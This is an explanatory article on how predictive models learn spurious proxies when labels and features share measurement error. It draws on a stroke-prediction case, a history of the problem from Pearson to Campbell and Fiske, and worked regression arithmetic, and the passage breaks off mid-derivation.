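# Spurious features that models learn when labels and predictors share measurement error

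## What is a spurious proxy learned from shared measurement error?

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from past examples to predict one recorded item, the label, from other recorded items, the features. The label is usually a stand-in for what people want to predict, as when diagnosis codes stand in for illness or arrests for reoffending. Sometimes the label differs from the truth in a systematic way, and the features contain information about the cause of the error. A model can then raise its measured accuracy by predicting the error along with the truth. A feature, or a combination of features, that helps it do so is a spurious proxy. The problem can arise wherever people train models on administrative records, questionnaires or human ratings. Psychologists and epidemiologists had names for versions of it long before anyone applied machine learning to such data.

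### A model that predicts recorded strokes

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) tried to predict which emergency department patients would go on to have a stroke. Their predictors were demographic details and the diagnoses on each patient's record from the year before the visit. They used logistic regression, which gives each predictor a coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the predicted odds of a stroke, and raising the constant *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds increase. The table below shows six of the coefficients they reported. The factors and their 95 percent intervals are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors.

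| Entry on the record in the previous year | Coefficient (standard error) | Factor on the odds of a recorded stroke | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior stroke | 0.302 (0.012) | 1.35 | 1.32 to 1.38 |
| Accidental injury | 0.285 (0.095) | 1.33 | 1.10 to 1.60 |
| Colon cancer screening | 0.242 (0.178) | 1.27 | 0.90 to 1.81 |
| Abnormal breast finding | 0.224 (0.092) | 1.25 | 1.04 to 1.50 |
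| Acute sinusitis | 0.220 (0.155) | 1.25 | 0.92 to 1.69 |
| History of cardiovascular disease | 0.218 (0.029) | 1.24 | 1.17 to 1.32 |

A past stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease belong on any such list. It is much less clear why an injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy or a sinus infection should be on it, with coefficients as large as the one for cardiovascular disease.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer explain the odd predictors by looking at how strokes get recorded. A blocked or burst vessel in the brain enters a hospital database only if the patient has symptoms, decides to seek care, and reaches a doctor who orders tests and writes down the diagnosis. The model therefore predicts "measured stroke", which combines having symptoms, seeking care and being tested. On this reading, predictors such as a colonoscopy last year or a doctor's visit for blocked sinuses mark heavy users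 of health care, who see doctors and get tested, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded.

The effect can occur even when both groups have the same rate of illness. Suppose that 2 percent of patients have a stroke, both among those who readily see a doctor and among those who stay away. If doctors record 90 percent of the strokes in the first group and 50 percent in the second, the recorded rates are 1.8 percent and 1.0 percent. Any feature that separates the two groups will then look like a risk factor, and a model that uses it will predict recorded strokes better than one that does not.

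In a talk, Obermeyer (2023) described work on blocked coronary arteries in which 98 to 99 percent of patients had not had cardiac catheterisation, the test whose result was used as the label. He called that result a good but imperfect stand-in for the truth.

The stroke coefficients are suggestive but not proof. The intervals for colon cancer screening and sinusitis include 1, so these data are compatible with neither having any association with a recorded stroke. Accidental injury and the breast finding are statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the interval for injury is too wide to show whether it predicts a recorded stroke more strongly than cardiovascular history does. The association with injury could also have a medical explanation, since a blow to the neck can tear an artery and cause a stroke, and a fall may result from an earlier, unnoticed stroke. It is harder to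 think of a comparable explanation for a benign breast lump, particularly in a model that already adjusts for demographics. Distinguishing care-seeking from real risk would require a count of strokes that does not depend on who seeks care.

Shared measurement error matters even when a model is used only for prediction, if the model predicts diagnoses rather than the disease itself. UCSF's biostatistics teaching slides, *Logistic Regression* (2020), list measurement of the outcome and predictors without error among the conditions for valid inference from a logistic regression. Someone who wants a good forecast and doesn't need to interpret the coefficients can often ignore such conditions. But if a hospital uses predicted diagnoses to decide whom to examine for stroke, patients who avoid doctors will get low scores, and doctors will test them even less than before, although their true risk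 may be just as high. For this reason, Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that imperfect measurement of both outcome and predictors can lead algorithms to reproduce and even magnify existing errors of human judgement.

### The basic terms

The *construct* is the thing one wants to predict, as distinct from any record of it. In the example, it is the stroke itself. The *proxy label* is the recorded outcome that people train a model to predict instead, here the diagnosis of stroke. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several proxies and their constructs: the cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for performance at work. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers in education use test scores as a proxy for learning.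 A *feature* is any recorded input the model uses to make its prediction, such as last year's diagnosis of sinusitis.

*Random error* is measurement error unrelated to the construct, the features, or the errors in other measurements. A clerk's typo in a diagnosis code is a nearly pure example. *Systematic error* follows a pattern, so it could be predicted from something else. For example, strokes may go unrecorded mainly among people who avoid doctors. This distinction is close to the one measurement theory draws between reliability and validity. A label is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Random error reduces reliability, but systematic error can leave it unchanged, which makes systematic error easy to miss. Two clerks may agree perfectly on which patients have a stroke code even if the codes always omit the same kind of patient.

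The label and the features have a *shared measurement error* when the features carry or reveal the label's systematic error. The unobserved source of that error is the *method factor*. In the stroke case, it is a patient's tendency to seek care and undergo tests. A *spurious proxy* is a feature, or a pattern the model builds from several features, that predicts the label because it tracks the label's error. For example, one visit for sinusitis is weak evidence of a person's habits, but the sum of a dozen minor diagnoses measures health care use fairly well, and a model can form such a sum without being told to.

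The association between a colonoscopy and a recorded stroke, if it exists, is spurious only with respect to the construct, which is stroke itself. It is a real regularity in the records and should recur in new patients from the same hospital.

### A causal diagram

A causal diagram represents each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. This case needs four points: the construct, the method factor, the label and the features. The construct and the method factor each have one arrow to the label and another to the features. The training data contain only the label and the features.

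In the stroke example, the construct is best defined as the blood vessel disease that ends in a stroke, because a future stroke cannot cause a past diagnosis. Diseased vessels lead to a future stroke code and have already led to codes for earlier strokes and heart trouble. The tendency to seek care makes a future stroke more likely to be coded and has already produced codes for sinusitis, minor injuries and colon screening. The features and label are therefore associated through both the disease and care-seeking. A model trained to minimise error on the label will use both associations, because the data don't identify the source of each one.

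The model learns a spurious proxy only when the method factor, here care-seeking, affects both the features and the label. If it affected only the label, the label's errors would still be systematic, but the model could not predict them from the features. A colonoscopy by itself would no longer predict a stroke code if care-seeking affected only the features.

In practice, people seek care partly because they are ill. This adds an arrow from the construct to the method factor, so evidence of care-seeking is also some evidence of illness. A single code can also lie on both paths. An earlier stroke on the record is a sign both of diseased vessels and of a patient who reached a doctor and had a scan. A feature can therefore be partly a spurious proxy, and its coefficient then combines the contributions of illness and care-seeking in proportions that cannot be determined from the records alone.

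The diagram in *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, is more general. It adds points for the decisions people make with a model's help and for information available to the human decision-maker but not the model, such as what a social worker hears on the telephone. The lines between features and outcome have no arrowheads because the direction varies. A hidden disease may shape a patient's medical history, while in other fields the features contribute to the outcome. The diagram is enough to define outcome error as a systematic difference between construct and proxy, but it has no separate point for a method factor. Explaining why the features could predict that error requires adding the method factor and its two arrows.

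### Three routes to a shared error

Features and labels can share measurement error when the same instrument or person records both. An employee who tends to agree with any statement will report high satisfaction and high performance on the same questionnaire, whatever the facts. Administrative data can also have this problem. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) discusses an algorithm for allocating extra medical care. Its features, which include detailed past costs, and its label, future cost, both come from the insurance claims system. A patient who needs treatment but cannot easily get to a clinic will have low costs in both the features and the label, and the model will correctly predict that the costs stay low.

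In other cases the features contain no error, but the label's error depends on something they reveal. Police record more offences where they patrol more, so a defendant's address, even if accurate, can predict arrest beyond any difference in offending. The same problem can arise when people label images. Obermeyer cites Gulshan and colleagues' 2016 system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina as one example of training on human labels, and in his view such an algorithm learns to automate human judgement. If doctors regularly misread a certain appearance of the retina, the model can learn their misreading because the photographs show that appearance.

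Shared error arises most directly when the label is computed from the features. Suppose a database marks a patient as diabetic whenever a blood-sugar reading exceeds a threshold, and the model receives the same reading as an input. A contaminated sample then introduces the same error into both the feature and the label. Here the method factor is just the error in one reading and involves no human habit. If the model has every input to the rule, it can learn the rule and predict the labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones.

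The routes can occur together. The stroke model took both its label and its features from medical records, so the same instrument measured both. Some of those features were also very likely quite accurate, and only indicated who uses health care. The difference matters in practice because collecting features from a separate source would help with the agreeable employee but not with the address, which would still predict patrols just as well.

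### Names in different fields

Several fields have a name for some part of this problem, but the names arose from work on different tasks and differ in scope.

| Name | Field | What it covers | How its scope differs from shared measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Machine learning | Systematic differences between the label and the construct, often between social groups | Wider: the features need not reveal the error |
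| Common method variance | Psychology and management research | Variation that measures share because one method produced them | Applies to any two measures, with or without a predictive model; leaves out accurate features that reveal the label's error |
| Dependent misclassification | Epidemiology | Errors in classifying exposure and disease that go together, even among people whose true exposure and disease are the same | Narrower: concerns categories, and requires errors on both sides |
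| Criterion contamination | Personnel psychology | Influences on a measure of job performance other than performance itself | In the strict sense, a rater who knew the candidate's test score; in the loose sense, any irrelevant influence, whether or not a predictor reveals it |

Epidemiology makes the finest distinction, between *dependent* and *differential* misclassification. Misclassification is dependent when the errors in two variables are correlated. For example, a sinus infection goes unrecorded in someone who never sees a doctor, and a mild stroke in the same person may go unrecorded too. Misclassification is differential when the error in one variable depends on the true value of another. A patient who stays away from doctors does not have a colonoscopy, so the record of its absence is correct, but the misclassification of strokes is differential if they go unrecorded more often among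 people without a colonoscopy. Shared measurement error, as defined above, includes both kinds because a model can exploit either.

Research on algorithms that support human decisions uses some broader terms. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, uses *target variable bias* to cover five problems: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. In its scheme, the last four arise only where the decision that the model informs can affect the outcome. With selective labels, for example, re-arrest before trial can be observed only among defendants whom a judge released, so the label is missing, rather than wrong, for everyone else. Two related terms can also cause confusion. *Label choice bias* refers to the harm done by picking a poor proxy, as when developers predict medical costs in order to find medical need. *Omitted payoffs bias*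 refers to things that the human decision-maker cares about and the label leaves out. A label could measure its own construct without error and still have omitted payoffs, since a judge may care about more than the risk of another offence.

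## Where does the idea come from?

Karl Pearson described an early form of the problem in 1897, in a paper on the measurement of bones. Anthropologists often summarized a skull by indices, such as breadth divided by length and height divided by length, and then asked whether the indices were correlated. Pearson showed that they would be, even if someone drew the breadths, heights and lengths at random from different skulls. He called this "spurious correlation".

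Udny Yule gave the reasoning in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, first published in 1911. Take three measurements that have nothing to do with each other, and write each as its average plus a percentage deviation. When the deviations are small, dividing breadth by length amounts to subtracting the deviation in length from the deviation in breadth. Dividing height by length subtracts the same deviation again, so a skull that happens to be short scores high on both indices. Let *v* be a measurement's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation as a share of its average. If 3 marks the shared divisor and 1 and 2 mark the other measurements, the correlation between the indices is approximately

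*v*₃² / √[(*v*₁² + *v*₃²)(*v*₂² + *v*₃²)]

When all three vary equally, the correlation is exactly one half. An exercise in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives Pearson's figures for the variation in a set of skulls: 3.89 percent for breadth, 3.50 for height and 3.24 for length. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between two indices built from unrelated measurements.

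Pearson's case can arise even when every length is measured correctly. But if an assistant reads the shared denominator too short, both indices come out too high and so share a measurement error in the sense used here. Modern records contain many pairs of this kind, such as cost per visit and tests per visit, which both depend on the same count of visits.

Yule cautioned in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that whether a correlation between ratios misleads depends on whether the causes under study act on the ratios or on the absolute measurements. If they act on the ratios, the correlation between the absolute measurements is the spurious one. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy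 of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, complained that researchers had largely ignored their warning about ratios, and worked through what happens when a ratio serves as the outcome or as one of the predictors in a multiple regression.

### Observers who err together

Pearson returned to the subject in 1902 with a paper on the mathematical theory of errors of judgement. Astronomers already knew that each observer has a "personal equation", a habitual tendency to err in one direction. Pearson found that people who judged the same things could make correlated errors even when they worked separately, although it was natural to suppose that their errors would then be independent. Herbert Hall Turner, who refereed the paper, thought its points sound and important, and supposed that they had gone unrecognised for so long because a diagram would not reveal them (*Referee's report by Herbert Hall Turner*,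 1901).

Averaging reduces error less when the errors are correlated. Suppose *n* observers have errors with equal variance, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n* times the variance for one observer. Ten observers with independent errors reduce the variance to 10 percent of its value for one observer, but ten whose errors correlate at 0.2 reduce it only to 28 percent. Adding more observers with the same correlation can never bring it below 20 percent, which five independent observers would achieve. The same formula applies to doctors who label images for a model, if they all learned to read them in the same way.

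Charles Spearman's 1904 paper, *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*, dealt with the opposite effect of error. Random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them, and collecting more observations does not fix this. Spearman showed how to correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule derived the weakening by writing each observation as a true value plus an error and assuming that the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true values.

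Psychologists still use Spearman's correction, and it works well when its assumption of uncorrelated errors holds. Suppose that two traits have a true correlation of 0.30 and that 80 percent of the variance in each measurement is true variance. The observed correlation is 0.24, and dividing by 0.80 recovers 0.30. Now suppose the two errors correlate at 0.5. This adds 0.10 to the observed correlation, making it 0.34, which is already too high, and the correction raises it to 0.425. A researcher who estimates reliability by repeating the measurements may do slightly better by accident, because the shared part of the error recurs each time and is counted as reliable variance. The estimated reliabilities are then 0.90, and the corrected correlation is 0.38.

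### Halo and the contaminated criterion

Edward Thorndike found shared error on a large scale in the ratings that army officers gave their subordinates. The rating form had separate headings for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) thought the correlations between the headings "too high and too even" to be believed. For three of the raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports higher correlations for another rater, who assessed 137 aviation cadets. In those ratings, intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

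Thorndike explained this as halo, in which a rater's general opinion of a person influences the rating of every specific quality. That general opinion is the method factor here. An officer's ratings of intelligence and physique would predict the same officer's ratings of leadership fairly well, partly because all three reflect how much the officer liked the person being rated.

Thorndike's evidence was incomplete, however, because he judged the correlations too high only by comparing them with what seemed reasonable. Fit men may really make better leaders, and one officer's ratings are not enough to separate that possibility from the halo effect.

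Psychologists who built tests for selecting staff met the same difficulty with the outcome measure. To validate a test, they correlated its scores with a criterion, some record of how well people later did the job, which corresponds to the label in machine learning. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, observed that psychologists had long insisted on validation, notably in the testing programmes of the Second World War, but had given little systematic thought to how to construct the criterion.

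They distinguished four faults, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) still teaches. According to SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a criterion is deficient if it omits something that matters and contaminated if it includes something irrelevant. It can also have unequal scale units or weight its elements wrongly. In SIOP's example of contamination, a supervisor knows an employee's test score, and the score may influence the rating as much as the employee's ability does.

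Supervisors' ratings can make a test look much more predictive than it is if the test scores influence them. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.20 with true performance, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If supervisors rate performance accurately, the validation study finds 0.20. If they add 0.3 points to the rating for every point on the test, the study finds 0.45, although the test predicts performance no better than before. If they had added the same amount of extra variance for reasons unrelated to the test or to performance, the correlation would have fallen to 0.18. An investigator who sees only the correlation cannot tell whether contamination related to the test has inflated it or unrelated contamination has slightly lowered it.

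Keeping the test scores from the supervisors prevents the scores from influencing their ratings, but other factors can still influence both the predictor and the rating. SIOP cites research in which supervisors' ratings depended on how much they liked a subordinate, what they expected of the person's qualifications and whether the two shared an ethnicity. If an interviewer with similar preferences scored the candidates, the interview score would predict those ratings too.

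### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske supplied the comparison that Thorndike had lacked. They started from the idea that every test is a "trait-method unit". Its scores vary partly because people differ in the trait and partly because they respond differently to the form of the test. Separating these two sources requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

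One of their examples, from a study by Mayo, is exactly that size. Peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, and the investigator also had an objective measure of each. The table shows the correlations, with the reliabilities of the ratings in brackets.

| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Objective intelligence | Objective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
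| Rated effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Objective intelligence | 0.46 | 0.29 | | |
| Objective effort | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |

Peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlate at 0.66, although these are different traits. Peer ratings and objective measures of the same trait correlate at only 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. Peer ratings of intelligence therefore predict peer ratings of effort better than they predict objective intelligence scores. The objective measures of the two traits, which came from separate procedures, correlate at 0.10. Unless these measures are very unreliable, intelligence and effort were only weakly related in this group, and most of the 0.66 correlation came from the raters.

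Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree to a useful degree, which they called convergent validity. That agreement should exceed the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method, and the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations regardless of method. The last three requirements concern discriminant validity, which is how well a measure distinguishes its trait from others. Mayo's ratings show convergent validity, but the ratings of intelligence correlate as strongly with objective effort as with objective intelligence, and both validity values fall below 0.66. The fourth requirement can't be tested because Mayo's data cover only two traits, which leaves no pattern to compare.

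Rated intelligence had a correlation of 0.46 with objective effort. If halo were pure error, it would not correlate with any objective measure. Peers may have formed a good opinion of people who worked hard and then rated them as clever. That general opinion would then contain real information about effort and be an error only in the ratings of intelligence.

Method effects looked even stronger in older data. In a study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, close to the reliabilities of the ratings, but each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Method factors can also arise without a rater. When Anderson measured the drives of laboratory rats with an activity wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly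 as either measure correlated with its own repetition. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where a rat had to cross a barrier.

Campbell and Fiske concluded from such cases that method variance was usually larger than trait variance. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and they conceded that their examples included few of the classic successes of psychological testing. To be fair to the field, they added a better data set, in which 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days, and an assessment staff also rated the trainees. Self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.43 for talkativeness, which were among the best results. However, trainees' self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with teammates'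 ratings of their talkativeness.

The staff and the teammates agreed far more closely, at 0.71 for assertiveness and 0.82 for talkativeness. There were legitimate reasons for this, since both groups saw the trainees from outside and both sets of ratings combined three judges. But the staff had also seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. Campbell and Fiske presumed that this had little influence, given how much other evidence the staff had, but they still treated the comparison between self and teammates as the safest. When a second measurement is used to check a label, high agreement can therefore mean either that both are accurate or that one influenced the other.

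Independence between methods is a matter of degree, and the matrix cannot establish it. One of the examples compares knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, tested with verbal and with pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61 percent of the systematic variance came from a general factor, about 21 percent from the form of the questions and about 11 percent from their content. The general factor could be real competence in both subjects or skill at taking multiple-choice tests, since both forms used that format and the same kind of answer sheet. Distinguishing these explanations would require methods that differ more or traits that have less in common.

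Whether a source of variance counts as trait or method also depends on what the investigator wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske noted that a tendency to agree with statements is a nuisance to one investigator and the object of study to another. Similarly, a hospital forecasting demand for appointments would treat care-seeking as part of the construct.

Researchers have since replaced inspection of the matrix by eye with statistical models that estimate trait and method factors. Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list three problems with these models: estimates that fail to converge, unclear distinctions between traits and methods, and disagreement over which model to fit. They propose applying the original logic to correlations between latent variables, which estimate the traits with item-level error removed.

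### Dependent misclassification

Epidemiologists studied the problem using categories instead of scores. Their rule of thumb was that if people misreport an exposure at the same rate whether or not they have the disease, the error will usually weaken the association between the two. Kristensen (1992) and Brenner and colleagues (1993) examined errors in exposure and disease that occur in the same people. Such errors can strengthen the association or create one where none exists.

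In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 20 percent have had some exposure and 10 percent have a disease, independently of each other. A questionnaire asks about both. Nine hundred people answer correctly, but the other 100, who are representative of the group, say yes to both questions regardless of the truth.

| | True number | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and disease | 20 | 118 |
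| Exposure only | 180 | 162 |
| Disease only | 80 | 72 |
| Neither | 720 | 648 |

Each recorded number is 90 percent of the true number, except that the top row also includes the 100 people who always say yes, since they are recorded as both exposed and diseased. The odds ratio compares the odds of disease among the exposed with the odds among the unexposed. The true ratio is (20 × 720)/(180 × 80), which is 1, but the recorded ratio is (118 × 648)/(162 × 72), or about 6.6. Many investigators would take that as strong evidence of a hazard.

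Inspecting each question separately would give little warning. Everyone with the exposure reports it, as do 10 percent of those without it, and these rates are the same among the sick and the well. The answers about disease have the same error rates. If the errors on the two questions had been independent, instead of coming from the same people, the questionnaire would still have recorded 280 exposures and 190 cases of disease, but the odds ratio would have stayed at 1.

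The example also applies to prediction. Of the 280 people who report the exposure, 118 (42 percent) report the disease, compared with 10 percent of the other 720. A model that predicts reported disease will rightly use reported exposure. But 28 of the 280 actually have the disease, the same 10 percent rate as among the others, so reported exposure carries no information about who is ill.

### How large is common method variance?

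A tenth of respondents saying yes to everything is a severe case, and psychologists have argued for decades over how much harm ordinary cases do. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff and colleagues, 2003) reviews the sources of such bias and the remedies for it, and is the standard reference for those who think the harm is serious. Their view has not softened. A 2024 review, again with Podsakoff as first author, is subtitled "It's Bad, It's Complex, It's Widespread, and It's Not Easy to Fix".

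Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, called it an urban legend that measuring two variables with the same method, typically a questionnaire, always inflates their correlation. Based on the evidence, he doubted that a method by itself inflates correlations to any significant degree. He proposed dropping the term "common method variance" and looking instead for particular biases that arise from the combination of a method and what it measures. For example, a respondent's good mood may affect answers about job satisfaction and about the boss, but it will hardly affect the age given on the same form.

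Some of the figures in Campbell and Fiske support him. In one data set, people rated themselves on five personality traits and also completed a self-report inventory that measured the same traits. The correlations between different self-ratings ranged from 0.04 to 0.47, and Campbell and Fiske found almost no method factor in them. The inventory had a strong one, with a correlation of 0.90 between two of its scales. Part of the reason was that its scoring counted the same item towards several scales, so an accidental answer to one question affected them all.

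The other side can point to work by Will Hobbs and Anthony Ong, which Eckles discussed in a post on a statistics blog. Survey questions with fixed answers often correlate very highly with each other, and researchers come to regard such correlations as normal. They are then disappointed when a survey measure is only weakly related to income or insurance records, or when an experiment moves a survey answer only slightly. A reader replied that measurement error can also lower correlations. One question about life satisfaction is a poor measure of well-being, so its correlation of 0.1 with income probably understates the real one.

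Both effects can operate in the same pair of measures. Suppose that 60 percent of the variance in each of two questionnaire scores comes from the intended trait, 10 percent from an answering style that affects both, and 30 percent from unrelated error. The observed correlation is then 0.6 times the true one, plus 0.10. Unrelated traits appear to correlate at 0.10, and a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.40, but a true correlation of 0.25 is unchanged because the two effects cancel. If the answering style accounted for 25 percent, with less unrelated error, true correlations of 0, 0.25 and 0.50 would appear as 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, all too high. An average over many studies could therefore show little net inflation even if individual correlations were badly wrong. Spector's evidence is a good reason not to assume that any two answers on one form share an error, but it doesn't rule out shared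 error in a particular pair.

Researchers have recently extended the argument to interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026), published online in *Organizational Research Methods* in July, argues that common method variance can create an interaction in an ordinary regression. Organisational researchers have commonly believed that it always weakens the estimate and so cannot create one.

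The belief holds in a simple textbook case. If traits, answering styles and errors all follow normal distributions and add together, the best prediction of one answer from two others is a straight-line formula with no interaction. The questionnaire about exposure and disease differs because a few people answer it in a wholly different way from the rest. If it also asks about a second exposure, again with a true rate of 20 percent and unrelated to anything else, and the same 100 people say yes to all three questions, then 10 percent of those who report neither exposure report the disease. The figure is also 10 percent among those who report exactly one exposure, but it is 76 percent among the 136 who report both. A regression with an interaction term would attribute the entire association to the combination of the two exposures, even though neither has any effect.

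## How does a shared error become a feature the model uses?

The regression in the questionnaire example described the answers correctly, but it was wrong about disease because the answers shared an error. The same thing happens with continuous scores, where the arithmetic is simple enough to follow step by step.

### A model with two features

Let *c* be the construct, say the severity of disease in a patient's blood vessels, and let *m* be the method factor, the patient's tendency to seek care. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They are independent, so care-seeking gives no information about disease. The label is a severity score from later medical records, which runs higher for sicker patients and also for patients who see doctors more often:

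label = *c* + 0.5*m* + noise with variance 0.25

The model has two features:

*x*₁ = *c* + noise with variance 1

*x*₂ = *m* + noise with variance 1

The first predictor could be a reading from a screening programme that tests everybody, and the second, *x*₂, could be a score for last year's visits about minor complaints. All the noise terms are independent of each other and of everything else, so *x*₂ contains no information about disease.

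Least squares minimises the average squared difference between prediction and label. Because the two features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is its covariance with the label divided by its variance. For *x*₁, the covariance is 1 and the variance is 2, so the weight is 0.5. For *x*₂, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 2, so the weight is 0.25. The visits score is useless for finding disease, but it gets half the weight of the screening reading.

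To see the effect of this, keep the weight on *x*₁ at 0.5 and let the weight on *x*₂ be *w*. The part of the prediction that comes from *x*₁ misses *c* by an average squared error of 0.5, whatever *w* is. The part that comes from *x*₂ is unrelated to *c*, so it adds its whole variance, 2*w*², to the error on the construct. The error on the label also starts from the 0.5 for *x*₁, and the label contains a further 0.25 of noise that no feature can predict. It also contains 0.5*m*, which the model reproduces with an error of (0.5 − *w*)² for the part it leaves out and *w*² for the noise that comes in with *x*₂. Adding these up gives

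squared error on the label = 1 − *w* + 2*w*²

squared error on the construct = 0.5 + 2*w*²

As *w* increases from zero to 0.25, the error on the label falls from 1.00 to its minimum of 0.875, while the error on the construct rises from 0.50 to 0.625. Training minimises only the error on the label, because the data don't include *c*, which is needed to calculate the error on the construct.

Adding the feature lowers the squared error on the label by 0.125 and raises the squared error on the construct by the same amount. When least squares adds a feature that is uncorrelated with the others, the squared error on the label falls by the variance of the new term, here 0.25² × 2. That term is also uncorrelated with *c*, so it adds the same variance to the squared error on the construct.

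Adding *x*₂ also makes the ranking of patients worse. It raises the correlation between prediction and label from 0.58 to 0.65, but lowers the correlation between prediction and construct from 0.71 to 0.63. If two patients are equally ill, but one is a standard deviation above average in care-seeking and the other a standard deviation below, their labels differ by 1 on average, and their predictions now differ by 0.5.

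### Why more features can make it worse

Medical records contain many traces of care-seeking, so suppose the model has *k* features like *x*₂, each equal to *m* plus its own independent noise with variance 1. Their average equals *m* plus noise with variance 1/*k*, and the best weight on that average is 0.5/(1 + 1/*k*). The resulting term has variance 0.25/(1 + 1/*k*), which is again both the gain on the label and the added error on the construct.

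| Features like *x*₂ | Weight on each | Correlation of their sum with *m* | Squared error on the label | Squared error on the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.71 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.89 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.752 | 0.748 |

The added error grows towards 0.25, the whole variance of 0.5*m*, while the individual weights shrink towards zero. With a hundred such features, no weight is larger than 0.005, so someone reading the weights one by one might well dismiss all of the features. But their weighted sum, which is the spurious proxy here, measures the method factor almost perfectly.

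Averaging works the same way on good features. If the model had *k* features like *x*₁ and none like *x*₂, its squared error on the construct would be 1/(*k* + 1), which is 0.50 for one feature and about 0.01 for a hundred. The noise differs from feature to feature and cancels, leaving what the features have in common, which is the disease for features like *x*₁ and the habit of seeing doctors for features like *x*₂.

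A large database usually has many features of both kinds. With a hundred of each, the model's squared error is 0.262 on the label and 0.257 on the construct. The method factor accounts for nearly all of the error on the construct, compared with a fifth when there was one feature of each kind. A model restricted to the hundred good features would have about twice the squared error on the label (0.510) but only one twenty-sixth of the error on the construct. Anyone choosing between the two models by their fit to the label would therefore choose the one that predicts the construct less accurately.

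Features can also measure both the construct and the shared error, as several severity scores from one clinic's notes might. Suppose each feature equals *c* + 0.5*m* plus its own noise with variance 1. One such feature gives a squared error of 0.58 on the construct, ten give 0.31 and a hundred give 0.26. Extra features help in this case, but the error cannot fall below 0.25 because their average converges to *c* + 0.5*m* rather than *c*. Training on the true severity would lower this limit only to 0.20, because the model would scale the average down by a fifth but still could not separate *c* from *m*.

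Comparing the features with each other doesn't reveal the problem either. Kim and Song (2026), in *Inference on Treatment Effects with Repeatedly Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls*, estimate the size of measurement errors from the differences between repeated measurements of the same person. Subtraction cancels the true value and leaves only the errors. Their method assumes that errors in different measurements are uncorrelated, and they point out that a person's reporting bias also cancels if it enters every measurement. They study treatment effects, with errors in the control variables instead of the label, but the same arithmetic applies here. The difference between two of the clinic's severity scores contains neither *c* nor *m*. A researcher would estimate the independent noise correctly but treat the care-seeking as part of the patient's true severity.

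### The general result for linear regression

The example assumed one method factor, independent of the construct. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) derive how label error affects any linear regression, as groundwork for a method of correcting it. They make no assumption about where the error comes from, so their results also cover features that are measured accurately but correlate with the error, such as an address that predicts how heavily police patrol.

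Let *β* be the weights that the regression would give the features if it were trained on the true outcome. Define the label's error as the label minus the truth, and imagine a second regression that predicts this error from the features and the true outcome together. Let *α* be its weights on the features and *γ* its weight on the true outcome. The first proposition is that regression on the faulty label gives the features the weights

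(1 + *γ*)*β* + *α*

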